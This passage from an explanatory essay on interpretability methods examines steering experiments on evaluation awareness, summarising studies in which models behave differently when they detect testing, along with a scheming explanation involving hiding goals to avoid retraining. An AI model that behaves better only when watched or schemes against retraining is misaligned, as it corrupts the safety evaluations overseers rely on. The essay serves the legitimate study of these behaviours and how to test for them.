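Labelling an edit correctly matters most when a safety claim depends on the label. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better during tests would get misleadingly good safety scores, so researchers have tried to alter this recognition inside the model to see whether its behaviour changes too.

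*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the difference between its average activations on evaluation texts and on deployment texts. Steering at several layers changed how well the model told test transcripts from real ones, how often it complied with harmful requests, and how it answered questions about whether its developers were overseeing it. Random vectors of matched size reproduced none of these effects. In other models, steering at a single layer hardly affected how well they told the transcripts apart.

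The random control rules out general disruption, but the direction could still carry something that usually accompanies tests, such as a recognisable multiple-choice format. When the researchers used prompts that separate format from purpose, one model's ability to detect evaluations fell from an AUROC of 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing. A small SAE experiment also pointed to formatting features. However, a probe for evaluation kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after the researchers reworded the prompts, so the internal signal does not depend on exact wording. In one of the three effects, the steered model labelled every deployment prompt an evaluation, which would also happen if the edit merely favoured that answer.

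*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two explanations for models that behave differently when they appear to be monitored. Such models may be scheming, hiding their goals to avoid retraining, or sycophantic, doing what they expect researchers to want. The researchers collected SAE features for each explanation, such as fear of detection for scheming and concern about ratings for sycophancy, and used them to steer the open model GPT-OSS-20B. To measure awareness, they had told the model to add type hints (optional annotations) to its code if it suspected a test.

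Steering with sycophancy features increased awareness about as much as steering with scheming features, so the result doesn't favour either concept. Testing only the scheming features could have made the increase look like evidence for scheming, though Baek and colleagues say they have not ruled scheming out. The two sets of features may share a component, or many other features might have the same effect.

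The labels are also hard to separate. The ratings features were active in passages expressing worry that a low rating could lead to changes in the model's future versions. That worry is about ratings, but it is also the motive in the scheming explanation.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* that an edit meant to reduce a model's awareness of being tested may act on refusal directly. Earlier studies had reduced awareness, seen fewer refusals, and concluded that awareness causes refusal. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, Feng and colleagues found neurons whose activity differed when the model wrote that it was being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual values for other text nearly eliminated such remarks, and the model also refused less often. Doing the same to matched random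 neurons had little effect on either.

Refusals became rarer even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. The researchers then compared the edit with a version that left the activity most closely linked to refusal unchanged. Remarks about testing stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned. The researchers estimate that the missing remarks explain only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, with a margin of error that includes zero, and that unspoken awareness could account for at most 39% to 47%. These estimates depend on how well one direction per layer captures refusal, and the researchers acknowledge that it does so incompletely.

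The same doubt applies to the change in compliance that Nayan and colleagues observed. The two studies even found effects in opposite directions. Steering Llama towards "evaluation" made it comply with harmful requests more often, but suppressing awareness in QwQ-32B also made refusals rarer. Awareness may work differently in the two models, or the edits may have changed different mixtures of concepts under the same name.

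### Controls for a specific claim

Editing random directions can rule out general damage, but it is a poor test of whether the original edit worked through a similar concept. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.036 with any feature, while "blue feathers" and "crest" had a cosine of 0.6 in the earlier example. An edit to "blue feathers" that worked entirely through "crest" would easily pass a random control.

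A claim about blue feathers therefore also needs edits of the same size to related concepts, such as crests, glossy plumage and blue sky. If turning down "crest" changes the answer just as much, the experiment doesn't single out colour. The researcher can also remove the overlap before editing:

d = d₁ − cd₂

With the numbers from the example, d is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Adding d leaves the crest reading unchanged but raises the blue-feathers reading by only 0.64. If the effect remains when the blue-feathers reading changes by as much as it did in the original edit, the crest reading can't explain it. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the overlap may have been part of how the network represents blue feathers.

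Running the edit on unrelated tasks tests for unexpected side effects. The edit has to be as strong as it was for the main result, since a weaker one could leave those tasks unaffected simply because it is weak. A wrong-target control is stricter because it checks that the edit produces the requested change rather than just a plausible one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used one on a small network that predicts how two colliding objects move. They edited its internal state once and let it predict the next 12 steps unaided. Edits to an object's velocity passed the comparisons with no edit, random edits and wrong targets. Edits to its position failed the specificity tests, although the network and the general approach were the same.

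Finally, the researcher should isolate the concept a second time, using a different method and different examples. A probe and a difference of averages derived from the same texts can pick up the same accidental cue. For evaluation awareness, the second set of examples could include tests that look like casual chat and real requests that look like benchmarks. For blue feathers, one direction could come from the SAE and another from pairs of photographs that differ only in the bird's colour. If editing the second direction also changes the network's classification from blue jay to nutcracker, while an equally strong edit for crests does not, colour is a much better explanation than something that merely accompanies it.
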